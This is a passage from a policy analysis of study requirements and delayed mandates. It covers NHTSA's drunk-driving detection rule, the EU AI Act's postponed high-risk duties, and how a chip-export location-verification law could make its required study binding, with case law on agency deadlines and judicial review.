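In 2021, Congress relied on an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, that the technology could save more than 9,400 lives a year. In its comment on the advance notice, IIHS (2024) raised the estimate to 10,158, or about 28 a day, if the technology prevented every trip by a driver with a blood alcohol concentration at or above 0.08. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving such a driver.

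The benefit would grow slowly, because a rule would apply only to new cars and old ones stay on the road for many years. A one-year delay would therefore lead to few extra deaths at first. But it would push back the whole process by a year, so the loss would eventually add up to a full year's benefit, about 10,000 lives if the technology worked perfectly.

The false alarms look less decisive when compared with the value of the lives saved. NHTSA values the harm from each death at about $14.1 million, so 10,158 deaths come to $143 billion. Once every car had a detector that was 99.9 per cent accurate, the lives saved would outweigh the 227 million false alarms as long as each one cost a sober driver less than about $630 on average. At 99 per cent accuracy, the break-even figure would be only $63. This comparison leaves out the cost of the equipment and the injuries it would prevent. It also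 assumes that drivers wouldn't disable the system, although someone stranded once a year might well do so.

### Two readings of the delay

NHTSA and the carmakers can reasonably say that the clause worked as intended. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), told NHTSA that any rule must be "data-driven" and practicable and account for unintended consequences and public acceptance. The Washington Examiner's *New infrastructure law will mandate drunken driving safety protocols* reported when the law passed that much of the technology was not fully developed. A fixed start date could have forced carmakers to install devices that stranded hundreds of thousands of sober people every day.

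Road-safety groups believe the agency can put off the mandate indefinitely. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the charity that asked the Senate for the provision, says in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that passive technology "already exists today". In its comments on the advance notice, MADD (2024) listed twelve carmakers, suppliers and research programmes that had announced such technology since 2007. In March 2024 IIHS urged NHTSA to speed up, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Calls on NHTSA to Move Quickly to Require Impaired Driving Prevention* (2024).

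An announcement is weak evidence that a product works. Toyota, one of the twelve, reportedly hoped to put its system in cars by the end of 2009, and NHTSA wrote in 2024 that it didn't know what had become of the system. NHTSA has better evidence on the state of the technology.

MADD has a stronger case about the agency's pace. NHTSA took more than two years to publish a list of questions and hasn't given Congress a target date. In 2026 it said it had not yet decided how accurate a detector needed to be. Developers therefore don't know what accuracy to aim for, and NHTSA can keep finding that their detectors fall short.

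A narrower mandate might have been possible sooner. In section 24220's opening findings, Congress noted that 68 per cent of fatal drunk-driving crashes in 2019 involved a driver with a blood-alcohol level of 0.15 or higher. If the first rule had stopped only those drivers, a small measuring error would mostly have affected people who were still over the legal limit. But the section's blood-alcohol option requires detection at 0.08, so NHTSA couldn't have used it to start with the drunkest drivers and lower the threshold later.

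Carmakers may also act without a rule. IIHS plans to add features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030. NHTSA is considering adding information on the technology to its rating programme for new cars.

### Attempts to defund or repeal the section

Opponents in Congress have tried to block NHTSA's work on the rule by removing its funding. The House rejected one such attempt in January 2026, and the requirement remained in force, The Dallas Express reported. The No Kill Switches in Cars Act (H.R. 1137) would repeal the section.

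Much of the opposition is about privacy rather than accuracy, so better sensors wouldn't resolve it. *Defining “Impairment”*, a newsletter article by uncoveredinvestigates, calls the provision a gateway to "always-on monitoring" of drivers in their own cars. The provision's text doesn't require remote control by the government, but it also doesn't limit what carmakers may do with the data.

The section's supporters have pressed for it to be carried out. In a letter to NHTSA's new head, Dingell and Lujan (2025), a Democratic representative and senator, said they looked forward to working with him to "fully implement" it. Delaying the rule gives opponents more chances to repeal the section, but it also means they have no cases of drivers stranded by the technology to cite.

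### What a chip law could copy

A chip security bill could easily copy the named criteria, but they would be more useful if the law also set a pass mark or made the Secretary of Commerce publish one early in the assessment. For location checks, the pass mark could be the share of honest customers' chips in Malaysia and Thailand that must pass. The right figure depends on how often the system checks each chip. With one check a day on a million chips, 99.9 per cent accuracy would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. Repeated pings would clear many of these, and a false alarm would normally lead only to a question, whereas one in a car could strand the driver. A chip rule could therefore tolerate a higher error rate than a car rule.

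The duty to explain delay would also be easy to copy, and it would improve on the June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act, which doesn't specify what happens if the Secretary's report is late. NHTSA's reports arrived late and without dates, but the public learned from them which technologies had failed to qualify and why. A chip law could require more, including measured failure rates and a target date for each mechanism.

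A final deadline needs a consequence if the agency misses it, and one would be easier to find for chips than for cars. A chip law could fall back on inspections. NHTSA has no obvious fallback, because section 24220 requires a passive system and the proven devices require drivers to blow into them. Most states require those devices only for people convicted of drunk driving.

Section 24220's lead time is a more doubtful model. Two years would help a small chip maker, which under the June text might get no time between the final rule and the duty taking effect. But the three-year maximum gives NHTSA a reason to wait until it is nearly certain that the technology will work. The agency had more freedom with automatic emergency braking, which the U.S. Department of Transportation lists among the technologies required by the same 2021 law. It issued that rule in 2024 with a deadline of September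 2029. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to 2031 because the technology had improved more slowly than expected. Road-safety campaigners called this an unnecessary delay, but carmakers at least have a published standard to work towards.

Other parts of the arrangement depend on which agency is in charge. The criteria for car-safety standards date from 1966, and courts have had decades to interpret "practicable". NHTSA also has experience turning safety aims into pass-or-fail product tests. BIS, as a licensing agency, would probably need NIST's help to write such a test for location checks.

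BIS would also face a harder testing problem in some ways, because a smuggling ring can hire engineers to study a chip for months, while a drunk driver might tape over a camera. NHTSA can count the deaths it is trying to prevent and could eventually check whether cars with detectors had fewer fatal crashes, but BIS would have to judge a mechanism's benefit without seeing most of the smuggling.

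## The EU AI Act's delayed duties: a conditional start date replaced by fixed dates

The European Union postponed duties that it had already enacted for "high-risk" AI systems. The AI Act of 2024 set them to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested starting the duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other support existed. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that condition and chose fixed dates after August 2026.

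### The first dates and the missing standards

The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and migration, or if they are products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. The duties for high-risk systems cover data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness, among other things. Under the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024), these duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products.

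These requirements are broad, and "harmonised standards" are supposed to turn them into specific tests and procedures. If a company follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the company has to design its own tests and hope that a regulator accepts them. Compliance is usually still possible, but it is more expensive and less certain. The August 2026 date was premature mainly because complying without standards would have cost more.

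The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributed the delay to late standards, a lack of guidance, and slow appointment of national authorities and the bodies that certify some products. It didn't explain why the standards were late. The Commission also contributed to the delay. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due on 2 February 2026 but were still in draft in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul Weiss.

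### How the trigger would have worked

The proposal was part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to several EU laws. It would have set the start date in three steps:

1. The Commission would adopt a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available.
2. The duties would begin six months after that decision for sensitive uses, and twelve months after it for regulated products.
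3. If those dates fell too late, or the Commission made no decision, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Commission could have moved the start of the duties for sensitive uses by about ten months at most. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, and even a decision that day would have started the duties only in late January 2027. The latest possible start was 2 December 2027, and a decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected the start date.

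The finding could also only make the duties start earlier than the final dates. If the Commission did nothing, companies would still have to comply from those dates, whereas American carmakers have no duty to install drunk-driving detectors until the agency issues a rule.

The proposal didn't define "adequate" support, which could include harmonised standards, guidelines, or "common specifications" (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself). The Commission could thus have started the countdown to the duties based on its own guidelines, before any standard was finished. It could also have waited for every standard, or never made a decision. The June 2026 chip text has the same weakness, because the Secretary of Commerce writes the recommendations that are supposed to limit the Secretary.

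The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, a formal comparison of policy options, because it said there were no options to meaningfully compare. This reasoning was hard to defend, since a fixed date was an obvious alternative and the member states preferred it within weeks.

### Parliament and Council choose fixed dates

The Council's presidency removed the trigger in its first redraft and made the Commission's two final dates the only dates. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), an explanatory note of 23 January, gives the reason as "legal certainty and predictability for the market".

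Most governments that discussed the point in their written comments agreed. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from 21 member states. In it, Ireland, Estonia, Sweden and Denmark supported fixed dates. Germany accepted that standards were indispensable but thought the trigger would prolong uncertainty. It preferred a simple twelve-month extension for both groups. If the trigger stayed, Germany wanted criteria for "adequate" and a stronger role for member states, whose authorities would enforce most of the rules.

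Austria wanted to keep the original start date and postpone only the penalties. Its authorities could then have advised companies or asked them to correct problems without fining them. This would have been a little like a pilot phase, because regulators would have seen real attempts to comply before punishing anyone. But companies would still have had a legal duty with no agreed way to meet it. Some systems also need approval from a designated body, and postponing penalties would not have created those bodies.

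| Option | Start for sensitive uses | Start for regulated products | If standards are late |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | Duties start anyway |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | 6 months after its decision, or 2 December 2027 if earlier | 12 months after its decision, or 2 August 2028 if earlier | Duties start on the final dates |
| Germany's preference, February 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Duties start anyway |
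| Austria's preference, February 2026 | 2 August 2026, with penalties later | 2 August 2027, with penalties later | Duties start, without penalties at first |
| Law in force since July 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Duties start anyway |

The Council settled its position on 13 March. Five days later, two parliamentary committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, for a report that also called for fixed dates. The committees thought the trigger would create unacceptable uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026), a trade press report. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, and the two institutions reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By then they had already agreed on the dates, but other disputes had delayed the package. An earlier attempt at a deal had failed in April, according to SCL's *European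 Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The adopted law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not include the trigger. The duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and no Commission decision can move either date. The preamble repeats most of the Commission's reasons for delay almost word for word, including the late standards, but omits the passage on the trigger.

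### What each kind of date guarantees

A readiness trigger guarantees time to work with the finished standards. Under the proposal, a company selling recruitment software would normally have had six months between the Commission's decision and the start of its duties, but it would not have known in advance when those six months would begin. In July 2026, it would have had to plan for its duties to start at any time between January and December 2027.

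With a fixed date, the same company is instead guaranteed just over 16 months' notice from the day the amendment took effect, and can plan its budget and staff around December 2027. But the law doesn't guarantee it any time to adapt to the standards. If they came out in November 2027, it would have a few weeks. The trigger wouldn't have solved this either, because the proposal's final date would have applied even if the standards were late.

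The law does set deadlines for some of the other support. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with existing product rules by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for those products start. It must publish guidance on how to monitor AI systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for sensitive uses start. For standards, the preamble says only that the Commission "should" have support ready "in due time". Estonia had asked for a firm duty to provide standards, specifications and guidelines before the new dates.

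The Council's draft would have postponed the Commission's overdue guidelines on high-risk classification along with the companies' duties. Denmark wanted the guidelines at least six months before those duties began. The final law excludes the guidelines from the postponement but doesn't set a new date for them, so their only deadline is still the one the Commission missed.

The strongest objection to the trigger is that it would have given the Commission control over the date without criteria for its decision. Companies and civil society groups would have lobbied it over what counted as adequate, and companies might have challenged a decision in court. Waiting for harmonised standards would also have created a conflict of interest, because companies help write those standards. A company could have gained time by slowing that work, though the final dates would have limited the delay.

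The case for a fixed date is weaker than the Council's note suggests, because August 2026 was also a fixed date. The amendment was published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties for sensitive uses were due to begin. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a notice from the law firm Garrigues, calls this "the very last minute". Until the amendment was published, careful companies had to prepare for August, even though everyone expected a delay. Finland had warned in February that adding unrelated measures, such as new bans, could push adoption dangerously close to August. Legislators added a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which had wide support but gave the negotiators more to settle.

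The new dates could move too. The omnibus took 250 days to go from proposal to law. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another delay by late March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. If the standards are still unfinished by then, companies will have to guess whether the EU will keep the date. A trigger with clear criteria might have been more predictable than a fixed date that companies doubt.

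The proposal could have reduced the uncertainty while keeping the trigger. The Commission could have published a list of the standards and guidelines it was waiting for, then reported on each one every few months. Companies would have seen the date approaching, and the decision would have been harder to manipulate. Germany's request for criteria was a step toward this, but the member states found it easier to agree on a date than on a definition of "adequate".

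### Who gains from the delay and who bears its cost

Businesses had been worried about the August 2026 start date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines, according to law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. They got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, without the risk of an earlier start. The Commission estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, but that figure covers many changes besides the new dates.

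Civil society groups focused on the people the duties were meant to protect. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and public interest groups urged the Commission to abandon the omnibus. It also reports that Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, warned that somebody refused a loan by a biased AI model might never find out or have any recourse. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to such decisions, so the warning is a little overstated. But those laws mostly help after the harm is done, while the AI Act would make a company look for bias before selling the system.

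Governments were less willing to accept delay when they thought the harm was urgent. The Commission proposed giving generative AI systems already on sale until February 2027 to comply with the AI Act's requirement to mark their output as artificial. Belgium admitted that the duty was difficult to meet without guidelines but opposed the extra time because of the danger from deepfakes, and Greece opposed it too. The final law allows until 2 December 2026, four months after the original date rather than the six the Commission had proposed.

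The delay also has a permanent effect for high-risk systems. The Act exempts a system that is already on the market when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment clarifies that selling a single unit exempts later units of the same type and model. If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the duties. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale.

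This exemption gives companies a reason to launch products before December 2027, much as Chinese factories had a reason to stockpile chipmaking machines before export rules took effect. Software may soon lose the exemption because companies update it often, but the law leaves room for argument about which changes are significant enough to end it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

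### The companies that had already prepared

The AI Act encouraged companies to comply early, but the delay has reduced the benefit to those that did. Suppose one company spent €500,000 to be ready for August 2026 and spends €120,000 a year keeping its tests and records up to date. It will spend €160,000 on that upkeep in the 16 months before the law requires compliance in December 2027. A rival that waits until then avoids those running costs and can use the €500,000 for something else in the meantime. The first company can still use most of what it built, because the main requirements have changed little, and it may win customers who care about compliance.

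The amendment moves AI-enabled machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the separate machinery law by August 2028. A manufacturer that had prepared for the AI Act may have to change its work to fit rules that don't exist yet. The EU reduced this burden by letting manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until machinery-specific standards exist.

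The chip bills have not created a comparable legal duty. Nvidia has already built its location tool, but it also has commercial reasons to use the tool, and no exporter has had to prepare for a statutory deadline. If Congress wants the start date to depend on readiness, it can put that condition in the original law, so that companies know about it before they spend money on compliance. The EU proposed its condition more than 15 months after the AI Act came into force, when companies had less than nine months left to prepare.

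## What makes a study requirement binding

A study requirement constrains an agency only if skipping the study or ignoring its result has consequences. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act is weak on this point. If the Secretary of Commerce imposed a mandate without first sending Congress the required report, a company that sued would almost certainly lose, because this version applies an existing exemption from most court review. A drafter could fix this, but would also have to decide who does the study, what result counts as a pass, and what happens if no answer arrives.

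### Who does the study

Under the June text, the Secretary writes both the study and the rule, so the study can hardly stop a Secretary who has already decided what to do. The obvious alternatives all have drawbacks.

NIST, which the trade associations wanted to go first, knows how to test security technology but is part of the Commerce Department. A law could make its findings more independent by having NIST's director publish them without the Secretary's approval, though the President could still dismiss the director.

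GAO is more independent because it works for Congress. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress can't give the head of GAO executive power, in that case the power to determine binding budget cuts. GAO can therefore publish a critique of a chip study, but a mandate that took effect or ended based on a GAO finding would invite a constitutional challenge.

The Secretary could also hire a federally funded research centre, a non-profit laboratory that works mainly for the government. Huizenga's June amendment lists these centres among the bodies to consult. A research centre would have less at stake in the answer than BIS or Nvidia, but the Secretary would still choose the centre and write its instructions. Having the law set the study's question therefore matters at least as much as who conducts the study.

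### What question, and how much proof

The June text calls for mechanisms that "effectively detect diversion" but sets no numerical threshold, so nobody can fail the test. A usable question would include two thresholds, one for how often a location check flags honest customers and one for how often it misses smugglers.

Suppose the law allowed a check to wrongly flag no more than 5 per cent of honest sites. Testers would need enough honest sites to tell a good check from a bad one. If they tested 181 and allowed up to four false flags, a check that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest sites would pass less than one time in 20, while one that wrongly flagged 1 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time. A smaller trial of 59 sites with no false flags allowed would give the same protection against a bad check, but the check with the 1 per cent rate would pass only about 55 per cent of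 the time.

The test has to count sites instead of chips because chips in the same building tend to fail together. A trial on 10,000 chips in three buildings would be closer to three observations than to 10,000.

Testing for missed smugglers needs fewer trials. If testers staged 29 diversions and the system caught all of them, they could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 90 per cent of diversions of that kind. The result would not cover methods the testers didn't think of, and a smuggler may use one.

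The law also has to specify what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. If seven of the 181 honest sites failed, the observed rate would be 3.9 per cent, which is under the limit but too close to it to be sure that the true rate is. Location checks would then be required in full if the law mandated them unless somebody proved that they don't work, but not at all if it first required proof that they do.

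### When the answer is no, or there is no answer

The table compares five ways of connecting a report to a mandate.

| Wording | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Secretary shall report" and, separately, "shall require" | Mandate | Mandate | Mandate |
| "May not issue a rule until" the report | Secretary may issue a rule | Secretary may still issue a rule | No rule |
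| "Shall require if" the report finds that the mechanism works | Mandate | No mandate | No mandate |
| "Shall require unless" the report finds that it doesn't | Mandate | No mandate | Mandate |
| June 2026: "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" | Mandate, as recommended | Little or nothing | Disputed |

The second wording is the usual study-first provision, and it protects exporters less than it seems to. The Secretary must wait for the report but doesn't have to follow it. Even if the report found that location checks don't work, the Secretary could still require them after the required number of days.

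Under the third and fourth wordings, the study's result does affect what happens next. The two differ only when the report is missing, which would not matter much if agencies usually met their deadlines.

### How often agencies meet deadlines

Agencies miss about half of the deadlines Congress sets for them. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, collected more than 4,320 deadlines that Congress set for 58 agencies between 1995 and 2014. Nearly 2,700 had usable records, and agencies had met between 46 and 51 per cent of those, depending on which kinds of deadline Atherley counted. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, add that agencies sometimes never issue the required rule.

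When agencies miss statutory deadlines, they often miss them by a long time. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) summarises a 2008 study by Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who found that about 8 per cent of the rulemakings they studied had a deadline from Congress. Agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for rules classed as significant. Financial regulators did worse after the 2008 crisis. Wu reports that Congress told them to write more than 400 rules within a year, and that they had written 224 by May 2023, nearly 13 years later.

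Deadlines still help a little. On average, they made rulemaking about 100 days faster, though the effect was small at many agencies. The difference may not be due to the deadlines alone. Gersen and O'Connell note in *Deadlines in administrative law* that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which might have moved at a different speed anyway.

Deadlines also have drawbacks. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies facing deadlines used interim final rules more often, and these take effect before the public has commented. They also warn that deadlines pull staff away from other work and can lower the quality of decisions. Atherley cites research linking deadlines to weaker economic analysis. If the deadline for a chip study is too short, the agency could deliver its report on time but without any measurements.

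Under the June text, a final rule is due one year after enactment. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and BIS missed that deadline by the average 386 days, the rule would arrive on 21 January 2029, the day after the next presidential inauguration, and a new administration might not want it. BIS could well be faster than average, because it doesn't have to follow the usual rulemaking procedure. Agencies that do follow it typically need 500 to 600 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one, according to Atherley, while the June text allows 95 days.

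### When a court will order overdue action

Agencies meet deadlines more often when judges set them. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 per cent of these deadlines. The threat of a judge's displeasure probably explains some of the difference, but judges often set a date after hearing from the agency what it can manage, so the comparison makes their deadlines look more effective than they are.

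Most lawsuits over late rules rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Under the APA, a court can "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case on that phrase is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Federal law required the Bureau of Land Management to keep possible wilderness areas in Utah suitable for preservation. Environmental groups said the Bureau was failing to do so, and they sued to make it protect the land from off-road vehicles.

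The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court can compel an agency only to take a *discrete* action that the law *requires*. A duty to manage land so as to preserve it is mandatory, but it leaves the agency to choose how, and enforcing it would have required judges to supervise the Bureau's day-to-day work. The Court contrasted this with a law that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. A court could order the Commission to issue them promptly but couldn't dictate what they said.

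If the APA applied to the June chip text, these two conditions would divide it up as follows:

- The duty to issue a final rule within a year is discrete and required, so a court could enforce it.
- The later enhancements are optional, because the Secretary "may" require them, so a court couldn't.
- The duty to recommend mechanisms that work well is too broad. A court might order a recommendation but not a good one.
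- The report itself is a harder case. The APA defines agency action as a rule, order, licence, sanction or form of relief, or something equivalent, and a report to Congress doesn't fit easily into that list.

Courts don't always order an agency to act when it misses a clear deadline. Wu explains that a few federal appeals courts treat the missed deadline as enough for an order, while most allow more time if the agency is acting in good faith and can't reasonably comply. Judges can hold officials in contempt but rarely do. Where Congress has set no deadline, courts weigh the length of the delay against the agency's other priorities, and the agency usually wins.

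Enforcing a deadline in court also requires a plaintiff with standing, meaning someone who has suffered a concrete harm, and Atherley notes that often nobody has. Members of Congress generally can't sue over a missed deadline. Outsiders with standing can be effective, as when WildEarth Guardians sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often over endangered species that the agency agreed to a joint work plan. A late chip rule has no such natural plaintiff. Exporters, the companies most directly affected, would mostly welcome the delay, and those who want the rule, such as think tanks and security officials, would struggle to show a personal harm.

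### Section 1762 closes the usual route

The June amendment removes most of these questions by applying section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to itself. That section, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts export-control work from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements and from its entire chapter on court review, including courts' power to compel delayed action and strike down unlawful rules.

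Exempting export-control decisions from APA review isn't new. The National Academies noted that the Export Administration Act of 1979 was the only major export-control law that shielded the Commerce Department's decisions from such review. The exemption is defensible because BIS sometimes has to act before a buyer can stockpile, and its evidence may be secret. But it was designed to let the agency move fast, which conflicts with the purpose of a study requirement, which is to slow the agency down.

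Courts can still hear one kind of case, a claim that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx challenged a BIS policy of penalising carriers that helped with illegal exports, even unknowingly. The D.C. Circuit agreed that section 1762 barred a suit under the APA, but said FedEx could still argue that the policy was *ultra vires*.

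To win that claim, a company must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary mistake about what the law means isn't enough, and the court gives the government extra deference on national security. FedEx lost its case, and the judges called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

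Eleven days later the same court, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). BIS had put a Chinese spinning mill on its list of restricted buyers over alleged forced labour. The 2018 Act requires BIS to list companies that threaten the United States in certain ways, such as by spreading weapons, but that requirement doesn't mention human rights. The mill argued that BIS therefore couldn't list companies over human rights. The judges disagreed, because another clause lets the Secretary take "any other action" needed to carry out the Act, and leaving human rights out of the listing requirement doesn't prohibit BIS from listing companies on that ground.

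Both opinions compared this standard with a doctrine under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, but this may not help companies much, because in June 2025 the Court confirmed that *ultra vires* claims are very narrow, in a case about a licence to store nuclear waste (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*, the justices also used the "Hail Mary" line. It came from a 2009 opinion by Brett Kavanaugh, who also wrote the 2025 decision.

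### Could a company challenge a mandate with no study behind it?

Suppose the Secretary never sent Congress the report, then issued a rule in December 2027 requiring location checks on every exported chip. A chip maker could sue, arguing that a mandate "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" does not apply without them.

The chip maker would very probably lose. No sentence in the June text bars the Secretary from issuing a rule before the report. The link to the recommendations can be read either way, so it can't be a "clear and mandatory" prohibition. The government could also rely on the Secretary's other powers, which the amendment preserves, much as it relied on the catch-all clause in the spinning mill's case.

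The company could also ignore the rule, wait for BIS to penalise it and raise the missing study as a defence, because section 1762 makes an exception for civil penalties, which require a hearing. But this would be riskier, since BIS can also take away a company's right to export, and no large exporter is likely to try it over a procedural fault.

Adding "the Secretary may not require a mechanism under this or any other law until 60 days after submitting the report" to the law would change the result. A rule issued without a report would then violate a specific prohibition, and the D.C. Circuit said relief is available for that kind of error. A company would have a good case if the report were missing, but not if it were merely bad, since the court won't correct ordinary errors of fact.

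It is also unclear whether anyone could force the Secretary to write the report. Section 1762 rules out the APA claim from the Utah case. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that judges had an older power, called mandamus, to order an official to carry out a specific and unequivocal duty. Section 1762 doesn't mention mandamus, and a report due on day 210 is a fairly specific duty. But the plaintiff would still need standing, so mandamus may be of little use in practice.

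That leaves Congress as the main enforcer. Section 1762 requires the President to notify one committee in each chamber, with an explanation, before changing the export regulations. The committees could then ask where the study was, hold a hearing or cut the budget. Those steps can embarrass a Secretary, but they don't invalidate a rule.

Wu suggests a different use for an exemption from judicial review, as a reward for meeting a deadline. Courts would give an agency less scrutiny if it met its deadline and the usual scrutiny if it didn't. A chip law could do this by applying section 1762's exemption only if the report came out on time. The June text gives BIS the exemption even if the report is late. Wu admits that the idea suits agencies that share Congress's aims but lack resources. It would give little incentive to a Secretary who opposed the mandate and was happy to miss the deadline.

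### What BIS did with an open-ended study duty

BIS has already been subject to a study requirement with no final date. Section 1758 of the same 2018 Act required the government to run a continuing process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and required Commerce to control their export. SEMI's *U.S national security*, a summary of the chip-equipment trade group's comments to BIS, notes that Congress did not define either kind of technology or the word "essential".

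The work went slowly:

1. The Act became law on 13 August 2018.
2. In November 2018 BIS asked the public how to identify emerging technologies.
3. On 27 August 2020, two years after enactment, it asked the same kind of question about foundational technologies.
4. In May 2022 it announced that it would stop trying to separate the two categories.
5. In August 2022 it used the section to control four technologies, including software for designing advanced chips. The United States and other countries had already agreed on all four in international talks.

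In June 2021 a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded that Commerce had failed to carry out its responsibilities under the Act. Almost three years after enactment, the department still had no list of foundational technologies. Commerce answered that it had issued four rules on emerging technologies and was working on more.

Both had a point. BIS did produce controls, and a single master list might have become outdated quickly. But without definitions, every consultation reopened the question of what BIS was looking for. SEMI argued that most chip technology should be excluded, partly because foreign companies sold similar products, and that controls should normally wait for other countries to agree. These are serious arguments, but if BIS had accepted all of them, it would have had almost nothing left to identify.

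BIS can act quickly. In October 2022 it introduced sweeping controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, using its general powers and without asking for comments first. It seems to have moved quickly because the White House wanted those controls. A study requirement with no deadline or consequence has to compete with the administration's higher priorities.

Staffing is also a constraint. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which much of the smuggling runs. That number may have changed, but CBO's estimate of ten extra staff for the whole Chip Security Act doesn't suggest a large expansion. One officer could not carry out a study that needs tests at 181 foreign sites, so BIS would have to use another agency's staff or the exporters' own records.

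### Studies as a delaying tactic

The Center for AI Safety called further study of chip tracking "a delay tactic", and the record on deadlines partly supports that charge. A study can help a rule's opponents without finding against the rule if it is late or inconclusive, or if it finishes under an administration that has lost interest. Opponents can also sound reasonable throughout, because asking for evidence is reasonable.

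A short deadline is the simplest way to make a study requirement binding, but it isn't sufficient. It saves perhaps 100 days on average, and agencies miss it about half the time. It also leaves no time to run tests, which helps an opponent who wants a thin report.

An independent assessor guards against officials who want a particular answer, which is a separate problem from delay. Using one may make delay slightly worse, since NIST or a research centre would have to negotiate access to chips and records that Nvidia and BIS already have. Requiring exporters to hand over those records would remove much of that added delay.

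Interim duties are a stronger answer because they reduce the harm of waiting. In the simple model introduced earlier, studying first is better when the average cost of a premature mandate, (1 − *p*) × *C*, is larger than the average harm of waiting, *p* × *H*. If inspections during the study prevented a share *s* of that harm, it would fall to (1 − *s*) × *p* × *H*. With *p* at 70 per cent and no inspections, a useless mandate would have to cost more than 2.3 times *H* to justify waiting. If inspections prevented half the harm, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 times *H*. This leaves out the cost of the inspections, but companies already carry out many of them.

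A default removes the incentive to stall. American lawyers call such a clause a "hammer", and Wu describes two, neither of which needed a lawsuit to take effect. A 1984 law on hazardous waste banned certain disposal methods outright if the Environmental Protection Agency didn't rule on them in time, so companies that wanted to keep using those methods had a strong reason to help the agency finish. A 1990 law on food labels made the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules final if the agency didn't issue final rules within 24 months.

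The waste ban could punish companies for an agency's slowness, and the food-label design works only if the agency has published a proposal. Congress has also tried withholding part of a transport office's budget until the office issued a rule. That would be a poor choice for BIS, which may be late because it is short of staff.

A hammer is a default rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline. Wu's main doubt about hammers is that Congress may not know what the default should be, because it delegates rules to agencies when it can't write them itself. This is less of a problem for chips because Congress can make inspections the default, even though it can't easily specify a reliable location check.

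### A model clause

The following invented clause combines these replies. "Exporter" means a company that sells covered chips abroad.

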